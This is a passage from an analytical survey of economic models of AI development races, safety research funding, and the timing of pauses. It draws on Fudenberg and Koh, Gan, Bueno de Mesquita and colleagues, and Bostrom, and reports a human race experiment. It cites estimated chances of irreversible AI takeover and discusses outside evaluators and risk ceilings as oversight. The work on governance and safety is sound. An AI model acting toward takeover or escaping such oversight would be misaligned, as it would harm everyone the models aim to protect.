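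In one of Reinganum's examples, all firms split the market equally, so each firm's share shrinks as rivals enter, and each does less research. Her formula implies that their combined effort also falls, so adding a competitor delays the discovery. This is a warning against relying on companies to develop safety techniques that their competitors can copy, although a group that doesn't seek profit need not behave like these firms. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, showed that some of Reinganum's results depend on the unusual assumption that firms discount their research costs but not the prize. Without that assumption, and with a long time horizon, her game becomes a special case of Lee and Wilde's simpler model.

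New money might also leave the total amount of R&D unchanged. Sah and Stiglitz (1987), in *The Invariance of Market Innovation to the Number of Firms*, let each firm run several projects and found conditions under which total R&D does not depend on the number of firms. Their related working paper, *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, reaches this result for firms that compete on price. According to *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity*, the result does not hold if firms compete by choosing how much to produce or if they form a cartel. Complete crowding out is therefore possible in theory but far from a general rule. These models also suggest counting projects instead of organisations, since one large laboratory may pursue as many lines of research as ten small ones.

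Safety funders can crowd each other out too. If a foundation pays for an eleventh group and other funders respond by cutting the first ten groups' budgets enough to lower each one's hazard by 5 per cent, the advance falls from 5.5 months to 2.9. If those hazards fall by 10 per cent, the advance disappears. If the new group instead draws attention to the problem and the other ten hazards rise by 5 per cent, the advance grows to nearly eight months. Hiring can have the same effect as budget cuts, because a new group that recruits its researchers from the existing ones adds only the difference between what they achieve there and what they would have achieved in their old jobs.

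### Groups of unequal skill

If groups differ in ability, their combined hazard matters more than their number. Write H for the present combined hazard and a for the hazard of the new group. The average advance is then

a/(H(H + a))

If H is 0.2, as with ten equal groups, a newcomer half as good as the others saves 2.9 months and one five times as good saves 20 months. The best groups may already have enough money, in which case the next applicant is likely to be below average.

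A single strong developer can account for most of the speed of capabilities progress. Suppose one developer has a hazard of 0.11 and nine others have 0.01 each. The combined hazard is still 0.2, but removing one of the weak developers delays the expected date by about three months, while removing the strong one delays it by about six years.

A lead also affects how hard people try. Vickers modelled a race in which the prize goes to the first player to get a certain number of stages ahead. The players work hard when they are close together. Once one pulls ahead, both try much less hard, and the leader is very likely to win. A grant to a group slightly behind could therefore make the leader work harder, while a grant to the leader could discourage everybody else. Applying this to safety research is speculative because it assumes that the groups care about beating each other.

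### Finding a technique and getting everyone to use it

A patent race ends with the first success, but an AI safety technique known to one group may still have to reach every developer who could cause a catastrophe. Stiglitz, Dasgupta and Gilbert find in *Invention and Innovation Under Alternative Market Structures* that under an efficient allocation of resources, people start using an invention as soon as it exists. But their *Strategic Considerations in Invention and Innovation* shows that a country that imports a resource may invent a substitute before it intends to use it.

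When more groups work at once, the first discovery of a safety technique comes sooner, but adoption by every group takes longer. Suppose that ten developers each take two years on average to adopt a known technique, independently and with a constant hazard. The first adopts it after about ten weeks on average, but the last takes nearly six years. With five developers, the last takes about four and a half years. If one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, then getting the slowest developer to adopt an existing technique could be worth more than finding a new one a few months sooner.

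### What a funder should estimate

A funder needs to know how many other groups have a realistic chance of success and would continue without the grant, and how strong they are compared with the applicant. The number of groups in the field is a poor starting point if it includes people who mention the problem but are not trying to solve it. The funder also needs to know whether the applicant's approach could work if the others fail. If it could not, the applicant would mostly speed up a search that is already under way.

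Suppose a funder expects a technique in six years, including two years waiting for a system to test it on. Ten equally skilled groups are searching independently, and the applicant would be the eleventh. Only four of the six years depend on the groups' work. If other funders would withdraw enough support to cancel half of the new group's contribution, funding it would bring the technique forward by 4 × 0.5/10.5 years, or about 2.3 months. Dividing six years by eleven gives 6.5 months, which is too high because it includes the two-year wait and ignores the withdrawn support.

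Other funders' response is probably the hardest of these quantities to estimate, because it depends on decisions they have not yet made. But a funder can ask them what they would do if it made the grant and if it did not.

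## Game models of rival AI developers, and one experiment with people

The patent-race models leave out the danger that a hurried AI developer may create for its rivals and everybody else. Economists have used more recent models that include this danger to study whether it makes rivals careful or whether they race anyway.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) published an early model of this kind, *Racing to the Precipice*. As Fudenberg and Koh describe it, each developer decides only once, and the wish to finish first can lead developers to sacrifice safety.

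An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two equal developers compete for a prize worth 100, and a catastrophe would leave both with nothing. A careful winner causes a catastrophe 2 per cent of the time and a careless winner 10 per cent. If both are careful, each wins half the time and expects 49. If only one is careless, it wins three quarters of the time and expects 67.5, while the careful one expects 24.5. If both are careless, each expects 45. Each developer therefore does better by being careless, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both were careful. Both being careless is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its own behaviour alone.

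### The number of firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. If the industry has a fixed pool of resources, splitting it among more firms shifts it towards speed, so AGI tends to come sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

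When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though the expected payoff from achieving AGI is negative. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose a firm gains 100 from winning and loses 300 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. If the firm stays out, its rivals have a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, so it expects to lose 120. If it joins, that chance rises to 42 per cent, but the firm wins half the time when there is no catastrophe, so it expects to lose only 97. It therefore joins, though it would rather nobody built AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model of investment under uncertainty in which, under some conditions, firms deploy as fast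 as possible at an expected loss.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, more resources can make AGI safer because firms can spend more on safety as well as speed, so a limit on computing power could make AGI less safe.

Other models differ on how the number of firms affects the danger. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had earlier studied players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, the danger arises once there are at least two competitors, and adding more makes everyone less reckless. Merging five companies into two would therefore increase the danger in Polborn's model but reduce it in the other.

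### How much time a common rule would add

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the timing for the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, each lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, with the safety share fixed at 5 per cent. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces the danger at every later level of capability.

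| Case | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| The same, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |

The figures for three racing labs are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He set the strength of the competition so that labs would choose to race at the scenario's speed. The other rows show what would change if the scenario were right. The common rule, which maximises the labs' joint profits, cuts capability research from 50 per cent of computing power to 0.06 per cent. It reduces risk so much only because safety researchers keep learning in the meantime. Without that learning,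 neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down in Gan's scenario.

A lab that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down by less than it does. Whether they slow down at all depends on the value of the prize. For a small slowdown by one of three labs, Gan's equations imply that the others also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would be worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less than that. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues are more hopeful, since in their model rivals should respond to a convincing commitment to slow down by slowing down too.

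Gan also found that if all labs published every capability finding immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. This is an argument for openness, but it depends on complete and immediate publication, because a lab that publishes late or withholds some results has a reason to race again. Foreign rivals can also use what the labs publish.

### When rivals slow down without a rule

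In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh asked when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without a government making them. Each firm can develop at any speed from zero to one and can change its speed at any time. The capability frontier is the leading firm's capability level. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate. A disaster can happen only while the frontier is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate of disaster is either constant or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold.

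The results depend mostly on three numbers:

- g is the speed at which safety advances, as a fraction of a firm's top speed. It lies between zero and one, so firms can always outrun safety.
- α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows if it develops at top speed while its rival stands still.
- β is the rate at which a firm's profit shrinks if its rival develops at top speed while it stands still. It is smaller than α, so both firms' profits grow if they advance together.

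The two patterns of behaviour that matter are racing, in which both firms always develop at top speed, and pacing. When pacing firms are level with each other and with the threshold, they advance at speed g, the same speed as safety. If one firm is ahead, it may wait for the other to catch up.

With a constant hazard, a short calculation shows which pattern pays better. Racing firms' profits grow at α − β a year, while pacing firms' profits grow at only g(α − β). Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to annual growth, but it exposes the firms to the hazard, which adds to their discount rate. Both firms do at least as well by pacing if the hazard is at least

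(1 − g)(α − β)

If α − β is 0.10, this cutoff is 5 per cent a year when g is 0.5 and 2 per cent when g is 0.8. Below the cutoff, either firm would gain by leaving a pacing arrangement and racing, so the arrangement cannot last.

Above a second, higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, racing by both firms stops being an equilibrium. When both firms slow down, each loses some of its own growth but also suffers less from its rival's. A leader that slows down alone loses growth without that benefit, so slowing is worthwhile only if the danger is larger. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The table uses α = 0.30 and β = 0.20.

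| Speed of safety, g | Only racing | Either | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below 5% a year | 5% to 15% | Above 15% |
| 0.8 | Below 2% | 2% to 6% | Above 6% |
| 0.95 | Below 0.5% | 0.5% to 1.5% | Above 1.5% |

(These regions compare the two patterns when firms respond only to the current state of the race. Fudenberg and Koh also study strategies that depend on past behaviour, and need a further condition on the discount rate to show that perpetual racing is the only outcome when danger is low.)

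A modest hazard can therefore make disaster more likely than a large one. At g = 0.5, firms facing a hazard of 4 per cent a year keep racing, and the chance of disaster within 20 years is 55 per cent. If the hazard were 20 per cent a year, they would have reason to stay at the threshold, which would avoid the disaster entirely. This assumes that firms know the hazard and care only about their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain.

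In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Suppose the hazard is 10 per cent, g is 0.5 and firms discount future profits at 15 per cent a year. Pacing is then worth ten times a firm's current annual profit, and racing only 6.7 times. Yet a firm that expects its rival to race regardless should race too, because slowing down would give up its lead for only a brief period of safety. The firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other starts racing.

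### What faster safety research changes

In this model, a funder who raises g keeps safety closer to the frontier if the firms race, and also gives them less to gain from racing. At a hazard of 4 per cent, for example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 makes pacing possible. But the firms could still go on racing, so they might also need an agreement or some reason to trust each other.

The firms' choice also depends on how far behind safety is when they consider slowing down. If the frontier is already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and the danger continues in the meantime. In the example with a hazard of 10 per cent and g = 0.5, two level firms would pause for up to about 3.2 years. If safety needed longer than that, they would race forever. With g = 0.8, they would wait up to about 5.4 years. If a safety programme starts late, the gap could therefore become too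 large for firms to think it worth closing.

Even very fast safety progress does not remove the racing equilibrium if the danger starts at zero and rises in proportion to the gap between capability and safety. When g is close to one, racing firms move away from the threshold very slowly, so the danger stays small for a long time. Pacing then sacrifices little growth but also avoids little danger. As g approaches one, Fudenberg and Koh's equations imply that racing remains an equilibrium unless the hazard rises by more than α(r − α + β) for each unit of distance, where r is the discount rate. With the numbers above, that limit is 1.5 percentage points. More patient firms, with a lower r, give more weight to later danger and are more willing to pace.

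If the hazard is constant instead, both cutoffs shrink towards zero as g approaches one, so fast enough safety progress rules out perpetual racing for any given hazard. Which case is closer to reality depends on whether systems slightly ahead of safety research are only slightly dangerous.

g is exogenous, so neither firm can raise it by spending more on safety, as the planner can in some other models, and a pause does not lower it. But if safety researchers need new and more capable systems to study, safety would advance more slowly when firms held back, which would raise both cutoffs and make pacing harder to sustain.

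### Hidden progress

Firms can respond to a rival's speed only if they can see it. In an extension of the model, a new system stays hidden for a fixed time before the firm deploys it, and it brings neither profit nor danger until then. A firm can therefore break an arrangement and race without being seen. By the time its rival notices, the firm has a lead equal to the delay multiplied by 1 − g. It keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on.

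Pacing can survive much longer delays when the danger is greater. With g = 0.5 and the same discount rate and profit growth as before, pacing at a hazard of 10 per cent survives delays of up to about five years and nine months. At 6 per cent, the limit is about one year, and at 5 per cent pacing fails with even the shortest delay. Secrecy does the most damage when firms have only a weak reason to pace. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company could reveal progress before deployment and so make pacing possible in more cases.

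*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a related race in which a firm that stops cannot start again. When firms have very unreliable information about each other, in some equilibria neither ever stops and disaster is certain. When their information is precise enough, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, although each would like the other to stop first.

More information can also intensify a race. Emery-Xu describes a model in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* in which rivals who learn they are close in capability may cut safety drastically to win. Open information is still less risky than secrecy in that model, except in highly decisive races, where a lead in capability is very likely to determine who wins.

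### Safer technology and riskier use

Safety research makes a given system less dangerous, but it may also encourage developers to build or deploy more dangerous ones, an effect called risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft for the Centre for the Governance of AI, models this effect for two rival states. Each state can wait until it understands a technology better, deploy a modest version, or deploy a powerful version that is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster for both.

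Suppose a state values victory at 100 and would lose 150 in a disaster. The modest version wins 40 per cent of the time and causes a disaster 2 per cent of the time, so it is worth 37. The powerful version wins 60 per cent of the time but causes a disaster 20 per cent of the time, so it is worth 30. The state chooses the modest version. Safety researchers then halve the risk of the powerful version to 10 per cent, which raises its value to 45. The state switches to the powerful version, so the researchers' success raises the risk of disaster from 2 to 10 per cent.

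If the researchers had reduced the risk of the powerful version to 1 per cent, the state would still have switched, but the world would have been safer than before. Stafford and colleagues found that safety improvements always reduce total risk once the technology is safe enough, and that this point comes sooner when the rivals are more hostile, because safety research then has less room to make their behaviour worse. In the example, a state that valued victory at 200 would have chosen the powerful version from the start, so halving that version's risk would have halved the risk of disaster. Hostility is still bad overall, since it only ever raises the risk in their model.

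Gan's scenario suggests a smaller effect. If safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive and the labs don't change their behaviour, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 63 per cent. When the labs respond by racing faster, it falls only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements he tried, faster racing cancelled between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain. These numbers depend on his assumptions, and neither model provides evidence of how much AI developers compensate in practice. But both models show why a funder should ask what developers would do with a new technique, as well as how well it works.

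Stafford and colleagues also considered who is likely to cut corners. A state that is far behind has little chance of winning, so it does not cut corners. A capable state that is only somewhat behind may gamble if it strongly fears its rival's victory, and the leader may take greater risks in response. In that case, helping the trailing state catch up could reduce the danger. When the rivals are less hostile, a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one.

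### Early deployment and waiting for others to test

Competition can also make firms too slow. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) modeled two firms that each have an AI system that may be unsafe. A firm can deploy in the first period and win a larger share of the market, or test its system privately and decide in the second whether to deploy. Deployment reveals whether the system is safe, while private testing gives only an imperfect signal. The two systems are similar, so each firm also learns something from the other's experience.

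If private tests are perfect, nobody learns anything more from early deployment. The firms would jointly earn most by waiting, but each may deploy early to avoid losing customers to the other. If tests are poor and the two systems carry exactly the same risk, fewer firms may deploy early than would be best for both together, because both would gain from the information early deployment provides but each would rather let its rival take the risk.

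Sometimes a firm deploys early only because it expects its rival to do so, and both would have waited if each had expected the other to wait. More accurate tests can make early deployment more or less likely. Choi and colleagues propose setting liability so that firms bear the same share of the harm as they receive of the benefits. For example, if consumers gain twice as much as firms earn, firms should pay for a third of the harm. This would align the two firms' joint interests with society's, but each could still rush to get ahead of the other. Where fear of missing out drives the rush, Choi and colleagues think direct regulation based on a risk assessment may be justified.

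The argument for learning by deployment assumes that a firm whose system turns out to be unsafe can withdraw it in the second period and prevent any further harm. That may hold for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for a system that could cause an irreversible catastrophe the first time it fails.

### An experiment with 338 people

All these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and put them in pairs. Each played a company developing a technology and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half and earned them more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after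 which each extra round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units of the game's currency, and tied players split the prize.

An unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback that would wipe out all of that player's earnings from the game. Only players who won or tied faced this risk. It was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The main analysis covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

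Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90 per cent than with 60. They found practically no difference (0.03 standard deviations). A separate measure of each person's willingness to take risks did not predict unsafe choices. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing that people were not behaving as expected. This group differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. The signs of the published statistics indicate that it made more unsafe choices, although one figure caption gives the opposite direction.

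The rules may explain why people behaved so similarly with maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent. A single unsafe choice was very profitable in both groups. In a nine-round game, which is the average length, two players who always choose safe development expect 59 units each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins by half a step, and their expected payoff rises to about 103 units with a maximum risk of 60 per cent and about 99 with 90 per cent.

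When the researchers looked for other patterns, the clearest was that people responded to their opponents. After an opponent's unsafe choice, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. This resembles the threat that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm races if the other does.

Fernández Domingos and Han also report that people who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often, but the evidence for this is weaker than their title implies. In the statistical model that best supports the claim, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third after a round in which both players had chosen safe development. That result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out players' first choices. After a player's own unsafe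 choice, the estimated relationship reverses, and players further ahead were more likely to choose unsafe development again. Simpler models of the same data also show a slight tendency in that direction. The researchers looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so the patterns need to be tested again on new data.

The game differs from AI development in ways that matter for timing. Players risked only their own winnings, whereas the theoretical models centre on a shared catastrophe. Players could not spend money on safety research, and waiting did not make the technology safer. They could see their opponent's last choice, progress and accumulated risk, but AI firms can hide much of their work. Every participant also had a rival, so it is unclear how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition and how much from the higher pay for unsafe choices.

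## Models of a single planner who divides time and compute

A developer with no rivals would still have to decide how fast to advance and how much effort to put into safety. Some economists model this choice as one made by a single planner. They leave out competition or reduce it to a deadline, which makes it easier to analyze what a month of delay or an extra unit of safety work is worth.

Two recent models take their main numbers from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026. Under one proposal, independent assessors would estimate the risk each AI company creates, and the government would limit it. In the project's example, companies at full speed take 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates coding to one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover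 during that time. Under the limit, the chance falls to around 40 per cent while the United States stays ahead of China. That is an average of roughly 1 per cent a month for each of three companies.

These figures are judgements, and nobody has measured any of them. The AI Futures Project said it was highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment, and offered the numbers "for the sake of example".

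### How safety research lowers the danger

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) builds a model around this example. As in his model of racing labs, a lab divides its compute, the chips and data centres that run AI, among customers, capability research and safety research. Here, though, a regulator can change the shares, which are 45, 50 and 5 per cent without regulation. Total compute doubles every six months.

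Safety knowledge again builds up as a stock, S, and the monthly hazard of catastrophe is

(state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Both kinds of risk depend on capability, and adding 0.69 to S halves them.

At the productivity Gan assumes, a month of safety research at the usual 5 per cent share of compute removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger, so halving that danger takes about eight months. A lab that put all its compute into safety could halve it in 2.9 months. Twenty times the compute makes learning only 2.7 times as fast because Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half has diminishing returns to compute.

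Nobody knows how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard of catastrophe, so Gan inferred it. He assumed that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share, would account for the whole fall from 75 to 40 per cent. This probably overstates the effect of research, because the AI Futures Project's risk limit would also push companies to use safer designs, monitor systems more closely and withdraw misaligned ones.

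This paper and Gan's companion paper on compute are drafts that have not been peer-reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's AI system Claude to derive the algebra and write the simulations, and says he checked all of its output.

### When a risk limit and a deadline conflict

A regulator might promise to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling and also to delay no capability by more than a year, in case a rival catches up. Gan shows that these promises can conflict. His ceiling is a hazard of about 0.049 a month for the whole industry, or roughly 1.6 per cent for each of three companies. The calculation has four steps:

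1. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. At that rate, the average time to a catastrophe would be about 11 days.
2. This is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve the danger about 5.8 times.
3. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months, so the lab needs at least 17.2 months.
4. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, which makes 30.

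There seems to be plenty of time if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. At half that productivity, the halvings take more than 34 months and no policy can keep both promises. Both can be kept only if productivity is at least 17.2/30, or about 57%, of what Gan assumes. Pausing or reordering the work can't get around this limit, because the calculation already assumes that the lab does only safety research.

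Doubling the maximum tolerated risk would reduce the number of halvings needed by only one and lower the break-even point to about 0.47. Another year of delay would lower it to about 0.41. Gan also tried starting risks of 25, 10 and 5 per cent instead of 75, and found that they made no difference if the maximum tolerated risk fell in proportion.

The assumed effect of the pause matters more. If the same 12-month pause cuts the risk only from 75 to 60 per cent, refitting Gan's equations with the same ceiling gives a minimum of about 31.5 months. The promises would then be incompatible even before allowing for further error.

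A real policy must also leave some compute for developing the system. Gan proposes that the lab do only safety research for up to a year and then follow its original development schedule. After a year its compute has quadrupled, so capability research needs only 12.5 per cent of it, instead of 50 per cent, to keep to that schedule. The rest can go to safety or to customers.

| Policy | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises (assumed value = 1) | Chance of catastrophe at the assumed productivity | Customer services lost over five years |
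|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of learning, then all spare compute to safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of learning, then 40% to safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |
| 12 months of learning, then 5% to safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |

The safest of these policies leaves customers with nothing for 30 months. Better evidence about safety productivity would be valuable because a regulator who could rule out anything below the assumed value would need to take less than a third as much from customers as one who could rule out only values below 0.69. Gan doesn't know whether any policy works for values between 0.57 and 0.69.

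Learning first also depends on early knowledge still applying to later systems. If half of that knowledge stops being useful as capability rises, even the safest policy in the table needs higher productivity than assumed.

A ceiling on monthly hazard can still allow a high cumulative risk. A lab that stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for 30 months would have a 77 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The policies in the table carry much less risk because they stay far below the ceiling for most of that time.

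### Why safety spending should come early

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks how much protection a regulator can get for a fixed loss of services to customers. He presents the division of compute between safety and capability as a quantitative form of differential technological development. In his main example, customers can lose 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received over 18 months, or about two months' worth. Capability research keeps its share of compute, so every capability arrives on its original date.

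If the lab spreads the extra safety work evenly, safety's share rises from 5 to 14.8 per cent and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 per cent. If it does more of that work at the start, the chance falls to 51 per cent at the same cost to customers. When the initial chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent instead of 75, doing more of the work early reduces it to 14 per cent.

Spending compute on safety early works better partly because safety knowledge protects everything that comes after it, and at the start nearly all of the danger lies ahead. Customers also lose less when a given share of compute is diverted early, because there is less compute and the systems are worse.

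"Early" here means early on the capability scale, not in calendar time. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of compute in safety and returns to 5 per cent halfway up the scale. The lab reaches that point only in month 15 of 18, because progress is so fast at the end. By then total compute has grown nearly sixfold, so 5 per cent of it equals about 29 per cent of the compute the lab had at the start. The amount of compute used for safety therefore falls much less than its share.

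The schedule depends on Gan's assumption that learning responds to safety's share of compute, not the amount. It also depends on how society values what it gives up. Gan notes that earlier growth models, by Charles Jones in 2016 and Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2020, reach the opposite result because a society that gets richer cares less about additional consumption and shifts more of its effort to safety. Gan's planner values each additional unit of services equally, however plentiful services become. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the 18 months, so knowledge gained near the end can prevent little harm.

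The regulator could instead take compute from capability research. Each percentage point moved delays the final system by about 0.11 months in the main example, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better systems. Allowing such cuts improves the best schedule by less than one percentage point. This result changes if capability research starts with more than about 64 per cent of compute, because customers then lose less from slowing it. Gan cites Anthropic's accounts, in which at least 73 per cent of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and some safety work, so capability research's share could be above or below 64 per cent.

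Spillover is a larger problem. Gan tested rules that a regulator must choose before learning how safety research works. In ten possible cases where safety work does not advance capability, ignorance costs at most 0.15 percentage points of risk at this budget. When safety work does advance capability, it can cost 5.9 points. (Both figures assume that customers can use all the compute that capability research frees when it ends.)

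### What a month of waiting is worth

The same model gives a value for a short pause. Its benefit is the safety knowledge gained during the pause multiplied by the danger still ahead, and its cost is the danger of standing still. Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly hazards. A 75 per cent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total of 1.386, because e^(−1.386) is 0.25. For a month's pause at the start, with safety research at its usual share, the net saving is about

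0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117

This lowers the chance of catastrophe by about three percentage points. A later pause helps less, and from just before month 16 it raises the chance instead. By then the system in use is dangerous, and there is little future danger left for new knowledge to reduce. If danger continued after the 18 months, a late pause would help more.

If safety research achieves nothing, a limit on capability research has no benefit and only prolongs the world's exposure to each dangerous system. In Gan's scenario, a limit that stretches the 18 months to 30 would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

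Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner make the general version of this argument in a 2026 paper. As Gan summarises it, they show that faster technological development can lower cumulative risk when staying at the current level of technology is also risky. For example, a world that spends 40 years facing a 0.5 per cent annual risk of catastrophe has an 18 per cent chance of suffering one. If it passes through the same stages of development in 20 years, the chance is 9.5 per cent. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as a single quantity that grows faster or slower, so their result does not apply directly to a policy that speeds up safety alone.

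In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the very start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything from it. The lab's compute keeps growing during the pause, so the lab later passes through the most dangerous levels more quickly. The result offers little reassurance because the model assumes that a sudden advance is no more dangerous than a gradual one of the same size. Many people worry about pauses precisely because a burst of progress might follow.

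### Slowing down early or late

The AI Futures Project thinks it is better to slow down late than early. A rule that limits capability research to a constant share of compute adds most of the extra time while systems are still fairly weak. The project would rather have that time later, when going too fast is more dangerous and more capable AIs can help with alignment.

Gan tested part of this argument with a 12-month pause that moves all capability research into safety.

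| How productive safety research becomes by the end | Knowledge that survives to the end | Best month to start the pause | Fall in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60 points |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 60 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44 points |
| Three times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 48 points |

A threefold rise in productivity justifies waiting only if early knowledge also loses much of its value, and even then starting in month 9 instead of month 0 improves the result by just three points. A larger rise could favour waiting more strongly. The disagreement is therefore partly a factual one about how much safety research improves when researchers have stronger systems, and how much of their earlier work still applies.

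A ceiling on monthly hazard also limits when a lab can pause. The lab cannot wait for better research conditions if the hazard would exceed the ceiling first. In the last case in the table, with a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, the pause must begin between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause would produce too little lasting knowledge to keep the final systems within the ceiling.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

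Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts a harm of waiting that Gan leaves out, the deaths of people whom advanced AI could have saved had it arrived sooner. He adopts a person-affecting view, which considers the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view would also include everyone who might live in the future, and Bostrom leaves that analysis for later work.

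He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. A launch that kills everybody with probability x and otherwise succeeds therefore increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The result is less extreme than it sounds, because under "never" people lose the more than a thousand years they would otherwise gain.

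Bostrom then lets people postpone the launch while safety improves. An example with his life expectancies and invented risks shows how the best delay depends on the rate of safety progress. About 2.5 per cent of people die in each year of waiting. If the risk of a launch is 50 per cent and research reduces it by a tenth each year, waiting one year raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 per cent, which easily outweighs the deaths. Waiting remains worthwhile until the risk is about 19 per cent, after roughly nine years. If research halved the risk every year, the best delay would be about four years. If it reduced the risk by only 1 per cent a year, it would be best to launch at once, because the added safety would not make up for the deaths. Bostrom likewise finds that the best delay is longest when safety progress is fairly slow but not negligible.

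On an impersonal view, ordinary deaths count for much less, because whether humanity has a good future matters more than who lives to see it. If the only downside of waiting in the same example were a 0.1 per cent annual chance of some other catastrophe that ends civilisation, the best delay would grow from nine years to about 38. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be best from the impersonal perspective if they lowered existential risk.

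By coincidence, the yearly rates of harm from waiting are initially almost the same in Gan's and Bostrom's models. Gan's first system has a state hazard of about 2.8 per cent a year, and in Bostrom's example 2.5 per cent of people die each year. But Gan's figure is the chance of a catastrophe for everyone, while Bostrom's is the rate of ordinary deaths in a world that carries on. Someone who cares mainly about future generations will see these as completely different losses.

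Bostrom's preferred schedule comes from a more detailed model in which the speed of safety progress changes. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors, and progress is moderate. Once they have AGI, he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In many of his cases, it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. Speeding up the work before AGI can even be worthwhile, because the period of rapid safety progress then starts sooner.

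This burst is an assumption of the model, not a result. The schedule also requires that people can keep a finished system in a laboratory without much danger, which they can't in Gan's scenario. There, running the final system for one more month carries a roughly 45 per cent chance of catastrophe, given the safety knowledge a full-speed lab would have by the end. Bostrom can put the pause just before launch because most of the danger he considers comes at launch, but in Gan's scenario the danger begins while the lab is still developing the system, so a pause just before launch comes too late.

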